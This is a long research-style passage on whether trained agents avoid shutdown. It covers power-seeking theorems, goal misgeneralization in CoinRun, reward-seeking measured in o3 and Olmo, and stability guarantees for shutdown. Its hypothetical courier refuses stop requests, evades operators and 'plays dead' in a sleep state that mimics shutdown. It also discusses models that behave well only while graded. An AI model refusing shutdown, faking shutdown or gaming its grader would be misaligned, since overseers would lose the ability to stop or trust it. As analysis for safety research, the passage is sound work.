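Even where a procedure would eventually become optimal, developers stop training after a limited time. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that this makes little difference. If a procedure converges to one that favors set B under most parameter settings, they expect it to show the same tendency from some finite time onward, under "rather mild conditions". Their example is value iteration, which calculates V* by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The starting values may be random, but their influence fades with each round.

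The conjecture is easy to confirm for a single orbit without ties. Once the procedure's probabilities are close enough to their limits, whichever set is more probable in the limit is already more probable. An orbit contains finitely many reward functions, so past some point this holds for all of them.

Ties can make the conjecture fail. Take the Pac-Man satisficer with a threshold of 3, and suppose that after t steps of training it chooses death with probability 1/2 + 1/t wherever two outcomes are acceptable. This bias toward death shrinks to zero, so the procedure converges to the satisficer in the table. But at every step after the second, four assignments favor death and only two favor survival. The mild conditions must therefore rule out ties, or at least limit how the procedure breaks them. For agents that are near-optimal only on average, we should expect ties in rare choices, because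 every option may be good enough.

Near-ties cause a similar difficulty, because no fixed number of rounds of value iteration is enough for all reward functions. If the initial errors are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, about 530 rounds guarantee the right choice where the action gap is 0.01. A gap of 0.0001 takes about 990 rounds, and smaller gaps take more.

Value iteration updates every state in every round, so it treats rare and common states alike. It can do this because it has a complete model of the environment. An agent that learns from experience updates only what it encounters. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q*(s, a) for each action in each state and revises it whenever the agent takes that action there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the best current guarantee for accurate estimates in every state. The main term in the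 amount of experience required is proportional to 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) points out that this dependence cannot be improved in general. The bound in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) has the same factor, plus a term for the hitting time, which reflects how long the agent takes to reach the least accessible parts of the problem.

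If the courier complies with and refuses stop requests equally often, each of those two combinations of state and action occurs in 0.0005 percent of episodes, and 1/μ_min is 200,000. If all four combinations were equally common, 1/μ_min would be 4, so rarity multiplies the main term by 50,000. If the courier refuses only 1 percent of stop requests, 1/μ_min rises to 10 million. Such bounds can be pessimistic. The courier's rewards never vary, so a single refusal could teach it that refusing earns more reward. But at the 1 percent rate, the first refusal would take 10 million episodes on average. The courier would have mastered ordinary deliveries long before then, with an average regret of about 0.00001.

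If the agent never tries some action in some state, μ_min is 0 and the bound becomes vacuous, as *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) notes. The conjecture then doesn't apply to that choice, because the procedure isn't approaching the optimum there.

An outcome can also be hard to find in a state that the agent visits constantly. Turner gives the example of an agent with a trillion actions, only two of which lead to a given outcome. With unlimited training, tabular Q-learning would find those two actions and choose them whenever that outcome was best. But after a million random tries, the chance that it has found either is about 2 in a million, so with any realistic amount of training the agent behaves as if the outcome did not exist.

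All these results are for tabular learning, in which a courier's response to a stop request doesn't change until the first request arrives. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so each ordinary delivery can also change how it would respond to a request. The network might learn to refuse much sooner than the tabular bounds suggest, or it might settle into complying and never learn to refuse.

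## What trained agents do in states that training never reached

A neural network outputs an action in every state, including states it never visited in training. What it does there depends partly on its competence, meaning how well it can foresee and steer the results of its actions, and partly on its goal, meaning which results it tries to bring about. One can carry over to a new state without the other. Suppose nobody asked the courier to stop during training, and an operator now does so for the first time. If the courier's competence doesn't carry over, it may freeze or swerve aimlessly. If it does, the courier may drive smoothly around the operator or pull over at the nearest safe place, depending on its goal.

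### Competence and models of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each agent is given a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the bridge and then the depot, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

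The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices, without examining the network's internals. Suppose each of the courier's attempts to cross a swing bridge succeeds with an unknown probability p. A researcher asks it to make 100 attempts and either turn left at the start and then succeed at most k times, or turn right at the start and then succeed more than k times. The first turn commits the courier to one of these results, and a competent courier chooses the likelier one. The researcher repeats the request with different values of k. If the courier turns right for every k below 90 and left from 90 onward, p must be close to 0.9.

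For agents that don't randomize, the error in each recovered probability p is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The error is at most about 0.045 when p = 0.9, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1. The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that randomize their choices, as long as δ is below one half. A randomizing agent still has to learn its environment, but the model a researcher can recover from it is less accurate.

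The bound is very loose for rare events. If p is 0.00001 and the other figures are unchanged, the error can be as large as 0.0005, nearly 50 times p. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. The permitted error would fall to p only if the agent could handle goals about 220,000 subgoals deep. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn low-probability transitions, so a very capable courier need not have learned that operators ever object.

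The courier might still know what would follow an objection, because a rare state can have perfectly predictable consequences. But the theorem implies this knowledge only by assuming that the agent is competent at goals that take it through that state repeatedly. It doesn't show that a good average score implies competence in rare states. It also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes permanent shutdown, and that the goals take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The courier with one decision per episode could be such an agent.

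The paper's experiment is more encouraging about average performance. It used agents trained on records of random wandering in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. But a simplified version of the recovery method still found the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A low average error can hide large errors about a few rare transitions. Random wandering also probably leaves little of a 20-state world unexplored, whereas a courier trained to deliver parcels quickly sees much less of its city.

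In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a similar result for agents whose environment changes while their objective stays the same. An agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which describes how changing one part affects the others. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without first experimenting on patients, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

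Their theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses, so it excludes MDPs. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequential decisions in 2025.

Tests suggest that models' competence now carries over quite well to unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and that a preview version of its o3 model scored about 76 percent that December. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 3 percent in May 2025, but GPT-5.2 scored more than 50 percent by the end of that year. Developers can no longer assume that a model in a new situation will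 be too confused to act effectively.

An accurate world model does not determine what an agent aims at. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective defined over the same variables. A courier that understands stop requests perfectly can use that understanding to comply promptly or to evade the operator. In the later theorem, the agent is given each goal, so the result doesn't establish which goal it would pursue if nobody supplied one. Richens and colleagues add that a policy can contain a world model that the agent doesn't use to plan.

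### CoinRun

The best-known evidence about goals comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that with enough levels and training time, agents learn a near-optimal policy for all CoinRun levels, though the coin was at the far right of every level.

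In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for something other than the intended objective. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

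Scores alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13 percent of the randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected 55.50 percent. Even the 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent had become better at avoiding monsters and lava.

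When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more random placement helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin collects about 55 percent of randomly placed ones, it loses only about 0.9 percent of the available reward by missing the rest in those levels, so it would still be near-optimal on average with ε = 0.01. Such an agent is therefore consistent with the performance difference lemma, but training on the mixture tended to produce a different one. A network can apply what it learns from a few levels to all the others, and a bound on regret doesn't capture this effect.

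How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

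Even 2 percent is far more frequent than the courier's stop requests. It amounts to 2,000 examples in 100,000 training levels, while the courier would meet one request in 100,000 episodes. Unlike in CoinRun, the courier's training reward favors the behavior that people don't want. If the courier learned the goal of doing what operators ask, it would stop when told to and give up the reward for that delivery. This could count as goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, even though stopping would be better for the child in the road.

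### Goals that fit the training equally well

In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same behavior in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens if an agent learns one of the many goals that fit its training and then gets a chance to avoid shutdown. They divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A goal is a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's action in every training state is optimal for it.

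The agent then finds itself in a new state, where one action leads with certainty to shutdown and the others keep it running. Shutdown pays its reward once. Staying on lets the agent reach various recurrent states, which are states that it can keep returning to, and collect a reward there on every visit. The proof uses a reward swap:

1. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutdown is optimal. Shutdown is then worth at least as much as going to any recurrent state and revisiting it. If the discounted number of visits is more than 1, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for a single visit.
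2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
3. Check that the new goal still fits the training. It does, because the swap changed rewards only in states that training never visited, and the agent can't get back from the new state to any training state.
4. Repeat the swap with each of the n recurrent states that qualify. Each swap produces a different goal, so every goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor staying on.

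Therefore, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine places to stay, that is at least 90 percent.

A higher discount factor γ gives an agent a longer horizon, so more places count as alternatives to shutdown. With γ = 0.99, an agent that travels to a place and stays there makes more than one discounted visit if it arrives within 459 steps. With γ = 0.9, it has to arrive within 22.

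Ninety percent is a minimum, and it is the exact figure for agents that value only one of the ten outcomes. If the ten rewards are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent can reach each of the nine places in one step, then with γ = 0.99 staying on is optimal for practically every goal. Even a place worth only 0.02 per step yields 2 in total, which is more than shutdown could ever yield.

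That result depends on rewards never being negative. If we subtract 1 from all ten rewards, they lie between −1 and 0. Staying on then brings a negative reward at every step, while shutdown brings one only once, and only about 4 percent of these goals favor staying on. Training may not reveal which case applies, because if every training episode lasts equally long, adding or subtracting a constant at each step changes the total reward but never changes which action is best. Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

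### Whether a trained agent learns a goal

The theorem also assumes that training gives the agent a goal and that the agent pursues it optimally in the new state, so the proof applies only if competence carries over completely. The world-model theorems make this more plausible for agents that can handle a wide range of deep goals, but they don't establish it for an agent that has only a good average score.

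An agent might have no single goal to carry over. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing language models by the many computations that influence their actions. Particular contexts can activate each of these patterns, and training increases or reduces their influence. A courier of this kind might have one pattern that speeds it up on a clear road and another that slows it down when it hears a loud voice. Its response to a stop request would depend on which patterns the request activated. No reward function would describe its behavior in new states, so there would be nothing to swap.

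It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it is pursuing some reward or following an arbitrary rule. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how well each explanation fits the agent's path, and they count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the reward explanation fits better. Even then, several goals may explain the same path. An agent that runs to the right in CoinRun could be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed further experiments to favor the first explanation.

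### Whether the goal is a random draw

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal uniformly at random from the compatible ones. They sort the compatible goals in CoinRun into two types, getting the coin and reaching the far end. Their definition allows many more, because it puts no limit on the rewards of unvisited states. A goal could reward coins at the right-hand end and penalize coins anywhere else, or give a huge reward for standing on a patch of floor the agent never saw in training.

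If training drew from this whole set at random, agents from different runs should behave differently in new states. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents behaved consistently across training runs that started from different random seeds. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. This preference for color over shape comes from the network and its training, and a uniform draw wouldn't produce it.

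Neural networks generalize through features that many states share, such as color or position. If the courier has learned to value delivered parcels, it will still value them on a street it has never seen, and it will be inclined to refuse the first stop request. If it has learned to value the operator's approval, it will be inclined to comply. Both goals fit a training history in which nobody objected. The share of couriers that comply depends on how easily a network learns each feature, and little on the number of unvisited states. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that supply more frequent feedback. By that reasoning, "deliver the parcel" has an advantage over "do what the operator would want", because it is simpler and comes up in every episode.

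Random choice is therefore a poor description of training, but a more accurate one would not necessarily raise the estimated chance of shutdown. If training favors simple goals, the share of agents that avoid shutdown could be well above or well below n/(n + 1).

### Whether the agent can return to familiar states

The swap works only if the agent can't get back from the new state to a training state. Otherwise, the rewards for staying on would include rewards that training has already constrained. Krakovna and Kramar note that CoinRun meets this condition, since a level with the coin in the middle never turns into one with the coin at the end. The courier doesn't meet it, because if it refuses to stop, it is soon back on an ordinary street making ordinary deliveries.

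The theorem no longer applies in this case, but the pressure to avoid shutdown may be even stronger. Suppose the courier's learned goal gives ordinary work a value of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. Going back to work is then worth 100, so the courier would prefer shutdown only if training had taught it to give being switched off a one-time value above 100, far more than anything else it does.

If the courier instead switched itself off at the depot every night during training, the switched-off state isn't new, and training constrains that state's reward. A developer could use these nightly shutdowns to teach the agent that switching off on request is a normal part of the job.

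Whether a state counts as new also depends on how states are defined. If a language model's state includes the whole conversation so far, nearly every conversation quickly becomes unique, and the model can never return to a training state. The assumption then holds almost automatically. But it is unrealistic to treat the rewards in these unique states as unconstrained, because the states have so much in common with training. A coarser definition makes the rewards easier to predict from training, but it also lets the agent return to familiar states.

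### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged values concerns the 2021 model by Turner and colleagues. That model includes neither training nor the learning of values, so he finds it hard to tell from it which other values an agent might easily have had.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem supplies part of what Thorstad found missing. In their model, training fixes an agent's values in familiar states and leaves them open in new ones, so the agent really could have ended up with any of the reassigned values there. This reply assumes that values in new states are independent of values in familiar ones. The CoinRun agents count against that assumption, because their behavior with moved coins followed closely from what they had learned. So does Thorstad's dislike of robbing old ladies, which extends to those he has never met.

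His other objection is about how to count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each Dreamland state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the agent can settle in any of nine states outside Dreamland, where it stays on, or any of 81 inside, then Dreamland contains the best state under 90 percent of the ways to assign 90 different rewards. With a single shutdown state in place of Dreamland, shutdown would be best under only 10 percent of assignments.

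Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. He sympathizes with the second answer but thinks it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

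The best reply is to take the second option and count only differences that could plausibly matter to the agent's goal. An agent that learned its goal from delivering parcels might care whether a parcel is in the van or on the doorstep, but not which sheep it is looking at. Dreamland is then a single outcome, however many states it has. An agent that stays on can still affect parcels, money and people, so it can serve many goals that an agent in Dreamland can't. This keeps the main idea behind the theorems but loses their precision. The nine places outside must be counted the same way, and if the courier cares only whether parcels arrive, they may also collapse into one or two outcomes. The 90 percent figure would then be meaningless, although a courier that cares about parcels would still have a reason to stay on.

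Thorstad also doubts that goal misgeneralization will be severe in advanced systems, because he expects the range of possible errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and it went on to hoard keys it didn't need. Thorstad notes that any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. But that explanation is evidence of competence, and a system can understand what its designers wanted while pursuing something else. His point about variety is stronger, since moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to change what the CoinRun agents pursued.

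### What varied training favors

Varying the training environments stops a particular proxy, such as reaching the right-hand end of a level, from reliably matching reward. Some researchers worry that it also encourages the model to pursue whatever the grader (the part of the training process that scores its output) rewards, a proxy that matches reward however the environments vary.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* provides a way to track such changes. The 2026 paper gives each output a, in response to an input x, a trait score s(x, a), and defines the trait level T as the average score over the model's outputs. A training update then changes T by

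Σ [π_new(a|x) − π_old(a|x)] × s_old(x, a) + Σ π_new(a|x) × [s_new(x, a) − s_old(x, a)]

averaged over inputs. The first sum, called selection, is the effect of making some outputs more likely and others less so. The second, called transmission, is the effect of changes in the scores themselves. If the trait is visible in the output, its scores don't change and only selection remains. Transmission matters for internal traits, such as a direction in the network's activations, because training can alter how the network represents them.

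Suppose the courier ignores people who wave at it on 20 percent of its trips, and these trips succeed slightly more often because they are quicker. If training raises their share to 30 percent, selection has raised the trait level by 0.1, although nobody intended to reward ignoring people. The courier may then also ignore its first stop request.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes and tests it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

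As a simplified example, suppose each training episode makes every habit that would have helped in it 1 percent stronger. Over 1,000 episodes of a single task, a habit specific to that task grows about 21,000-fold, and so does the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If ten tasks share the 1,000 episodes equally, each specific habit grows only 2.7-fold, while the general habit still grows 21,000-fold and overtakes the others even if it started a thousand times weaker. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start.

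In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in real models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style 80 percent of the time and the second uses it 30 percent of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority helps distinguish a model that acts to satisfy its grader from one that uses the grader's preference as evidence of what people want.

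They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared in one test of honesty, where a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise but had little effect on the early version.

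To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

A reward-seeking courier would stop for the operator if it believed the grader rewarded stopping, and drive on if it believed the grader rewarded driving on. If it concluded nobody was grading the episode, its good record in training would be a poor guide to its behavior. Varied training tasks wouldn't expose the problem, because a courier that cares about the operator and one that cares about the grader can behave identically while they are being graded.

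The evidence that ordinary training produces such models is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The rise in o3 may therefore depend on the model or on how much reinforcement learning it received. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that lead a model to score as well as possible in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One way it mentions to let well-intentioned models score nearly as well is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked.

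Traits that developers want can also spread beyond the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI study that had rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the benefits extended to kinds of tasks left out of training, and the model became harder to corrupt with prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona. They got much weaker results with other models and attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

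## Safety guarantees that survive small errors and small changes

If an agent shuts down when it should in one environment, a developer may want to know whether it will do the same in a slightly different one. Gunter and colleagues studied this question for agents that are near-optimal in every state and for agents with a fixed, smooth policy, such as language models. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

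### Environments in which near-optimal agents shut down

An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy that is within ε of optimal in every state reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. This is a property of the environment and its reward function, not of a particular agent. It holds only if the reward favors shutting down, so the courier's environment, which gives a reward of 1 for ignoring the operator, is not (N, ε)-safe.

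Suppose instead that the courier has finished its deliveries and loses 0.1 for each step it stays on the road, with γ = 0.99. Switching off stops the losses. A courier within 0.01 of optimal can keep driving with at most 9 percent probability at each step, so it switches off after about 1.1 steps on average. The environment is therefore (2, 0.01)-safe. If the allowed loss is 1, the average can be as high as 12 steps. If the allowed loss is more than 10, the courier can drive forever.

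### Measuring how similar two environments are

Gunter and colleagues compare environments using the bisimulation distance, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup developed in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) to measure how alike two states are. An older notion, bisimulation, treats two states as equivalent if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Ferns and colleagues considered this too strict. Two streets that lead to the depot with probabilities 0.500 and 0.501 are not equivalent under bisimulation, although the difference hardly matters.

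The distance between states s and t is instead

d(s, t) = largest value over actions a of [(1 − γ) × difference in reward + γ × W]

W compares the probabilities of the next states, treated as piles of earth. It is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. The definition is recursive, because the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow. For the two streets, W is 0.001 times the distance between the depot and the alternative destination.

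The distance between two environments is the largest gap between any state in either one and its closest counterpart in the other. So a state the agent meets once in 100,000 episodes counts as much as one it meets every day.

### The first stability theorem

Suppose an environment is (N, ε)-safe. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is some δ > 0 such that every environment within distance δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are isolated, meaning that every other state is more than √δ away from them.

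1. Merge equivalent states in the original environment, and match each state in the new environment with its counterpart there.
2. Take any policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment and copy it to the original. Rewards and transitions are so similar that the policy is within ε of optimal there, so it shuts down within N steps on average.
3. Compare the policy's transition probabilities in the two environments. Moving a probability q between states more than √δ apart adds more than q√δ to W. Since W is at most about δ, q can be at most about √δ.
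4. Choose δ small enough that these differences add at most one step to the average time before shutdown.

The theorem doesn't give a value for δ, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. For example, an agent that shuts down with probability 1/100 at each step takes 100 steps on average to shut down. If that probability falls by 0.0001, the average rises to 101 steps. By the argument in step 3, δ could then be no more than about 10⁻⁸.

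The proof also requires δ to be less than half the distance between any two non-equivalent states of the original environment. If two streets are identical except that a delivery earns 1 on one and 0.999 on the other, they are 0.00001 apart when γ = 0.99, so δ must be below 0.000005. A detailed model of a city would contain many such pairs. Calculating the distances also takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, it takes more than 100,000 times as long when there are ten times as many states.

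### Playing dead

The isolation condition excludes states that resemble shutdown but let the agent come back. Gunter and colleagues show that the theorem fails without this condition by adding one such state to a safe environment. They call the resulting behavior "playing dead" and compare it to the behavior of digital organisms in simulated evolution experiments.

Suppose the depot's off switch now puts the courier into a sleep mode. One action during sleep earns a reward of 0.000001 and has a one in a million chance of waking the courier and sending it back to work. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, sleep is at most about 0.0001 away from shutdown. But the courier hasn't shut down, because it wakes after a million steps on average, or about 12 days at one step per second. Reducing the chance of waking brings the two states closer together but doesn't make the environment safe.

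In the published construction, every action that used to lead to shutdown leads to the look-alike state instead. No policy can then reach real shutdown, so the example describes a faulty off switch better than a deceptive agent. To give the agent a choice, suppose the depot has two switches, one that leads to sleep and one that still leads to shutdown. If being back at work is worth 1, sleep is worth about 0.0002 and shutdown 0. An optimal courier would choose sleep. A courier within 0.01 of optimal could choose either, so the guarantee fails, because it has to cover every near-optimal policy. The operator would care a great deal about which switch the courier used, even though the difference in reward is negligible.

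Sleep looks so much like shutdown partly because discounting makes anything a million steps away almost worthless. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define distances that don't need discounting. Each distance is the value of a game in which a challenger picks an action in one state to expose a difference in reward, and a matcher picks the most similar action in the other. Without discounting, the tiny rewards during sleep add up to 1 on average before the courier wakes, so sleep is at least 1 away from shutdown however small the chance of waking. If the courier can keep returning to sleep, the distance is infinite. Playing dead would therefore count as a large change under this measure, but the stability theorem uses the discounted distance.

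### What counts as safe

The theorem covers only the number of steps until shutdown, not what happens before it. A courier that pushes past the operator, finishes its round and switches off at the depot could satisfy the definition. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting a shutdown as safe only if it comes within, say, five minutes of deployment, or only if the agent hasn't created copies of itself elsewhere, though the second condition may be hard to measure.

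An environment can also qualify as safe for a trivial reason. If every action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently breaking the courier, every policy stops within 1,000 steps on average. The environment is therefore (1,000, ε)-safe for any ε, even if the courier never obeys anyone.

The developer must also know the reward for which the agent is near-optimal, so the theorem gives no protection against goal misgeneralization. The reward must encourage shutdown, as one with heavy discounting might, but it doesn't have to reflect human values. The theorem also requires near-optimality in every state, which Gunter and colleagues think may be achievable in constrained settings such as chess but is extremely unlikely ever to be achieved for real-world goals.

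### A fixed policy in a changing environment

Their second theorem avoids both requirements. It applies to one particular policy, which needn't be near-optimal for any reward, and limits how much the probability of eventually shutting down can fall when the environment changes. For a language model, a state consists of an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the input inside the model, and facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce.

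The size of a change has two parts:

½ × number of states × b × total movement of the embeddings + total change in transition probabilities

Here b is an upper limit on how quickly the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of shutting down falls by at most the size of the change times

k(1 + k) × number of safe states, where k = 1/(1 − λ)

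λ measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. If it has a 10 percent chance of leaving them at each step, λ is 0.9 and k is 10. With one safe state, a change of size 0.0001 can then lower the probability of shutdown by at most 0.011. If the chance of leaving is 1 percent, k is 100 and the limit rises to 1.01, which rules nothing out. The probability can jump upward after a tiny change, because a new transition may open a way out of a place where the agent was stuck, but it can't suddenly drop.

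The formula adds up movements over all states and then multiplies by the number of states, so the limit quickly becomes too loose to use. Suppose there are 1,000 states, b is 1 and every embedding moves by one millionth. The change has size 0.5, and with k = 10 the limit on the fall in probability is 55, but no probability can fall by more than 1.

For real language models, b may also be very large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while limiting how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. A 145-million-parameter model with a limit below 10 predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39 percent for an unconstrained model. They had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴ to match the unconstrained model. That limit covers the worst case,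 and the model's largest internal values in use suggested that it was operating far from that extreme. The shutdown theorem requires a limit only near the inputs in question, where sensitivity may be much lower. But Newhouse and colleagues note that finding a network's exact maximum sensitivity is computationally hard, so researchers usually use looser limits.

A developer can estimate the probability of shutdown by running the model many times from its usual starting states, which makes the second theorem easier to apply than the first. But the theorem concerns an average over those states, which can hide consistent failures in a rare situation.

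### Whether rare states are close to ordinary ones

A stop request can be close to ordinary situations without good behavior carrying over to it. The bisimulation distance between the courier's states with and without the request is zero, because each action has the same reward and result in both. The best action for the reward is therefore to deliver, even when the courier has been asked to stop.

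If the reward includes a penalty of 100,001 for ignoring a request, the states are far apart. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states more generally that if the distance gives full weight to immediate rewards, the highest values available from two states differ by at most the distance between them. A state that offers much more reward than any ordinary state therefore can't be close to an ordinary state. The depot with unlocked accounts has no close counterpart in an environment where the courier can earn at most 1. Adding that depot violates the first theorem's conditions, even if the courier would almost never find it.

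A rare state can be close to ordinary ones if the reward doesn't reflect what makes it important, but then closeness gives no reason to expect the behavior people want. If the reward does reflect the state's importance, the state is usually too far from ordinary states for the theorem to apply.

Distances between embeddings don't depend on reward. A real stop request may have almost the same embedding as a staged one, in which case a smooth policy must respond similarly to both. This seems to be the most promising use of the second theorem, but Gunter and colleagues expect it to become harder as models improve, because a model that is better at telling tests from real use will represent them more differently. Developers can at least measure whether the distance is growing.

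### Giving obedience priority

Instead of finding environments whose reward already favors shutdown, a developer can build obedience into the objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for corrigibility, which here includes accepting shutdown. In the simplest version, an assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its objective is a weighted sum of five scores, in descending order of weight:

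- waiting for approval;
- keeping the off switch usable;
- telling the truth;
- avoiding irreversible effects;
- doing the task.

The gaps between the weights ensure that better task performance can't compensate for acting without approval, lying or causing an irreversible effect. Each of these failures costs at least a fixed margin, Δ₁, Δ₂ or Δ₃. Nayebi proves that the probability of any failure is at most

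(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

If all three margins are 10 and both errors are 0.02, the limit is 3 percent. The proof replaces each unapproved action with waiting, which gains at least Δ₁ each time. A policy that often acted without approval would therefore fall far short of the best available policy.

"Near-optimal" means something different for each of the two errors. Planning error is the expected utility the assistant loses compared with the best policy, so it is an average over the situations that arise. Model error is the largest difference between the learned objective and the true one in any possible history, however rare. The paper's abstract says the scores are learned to a given mean-squared error, which would be an average, but the theorems assume a limit on the worst-case error.

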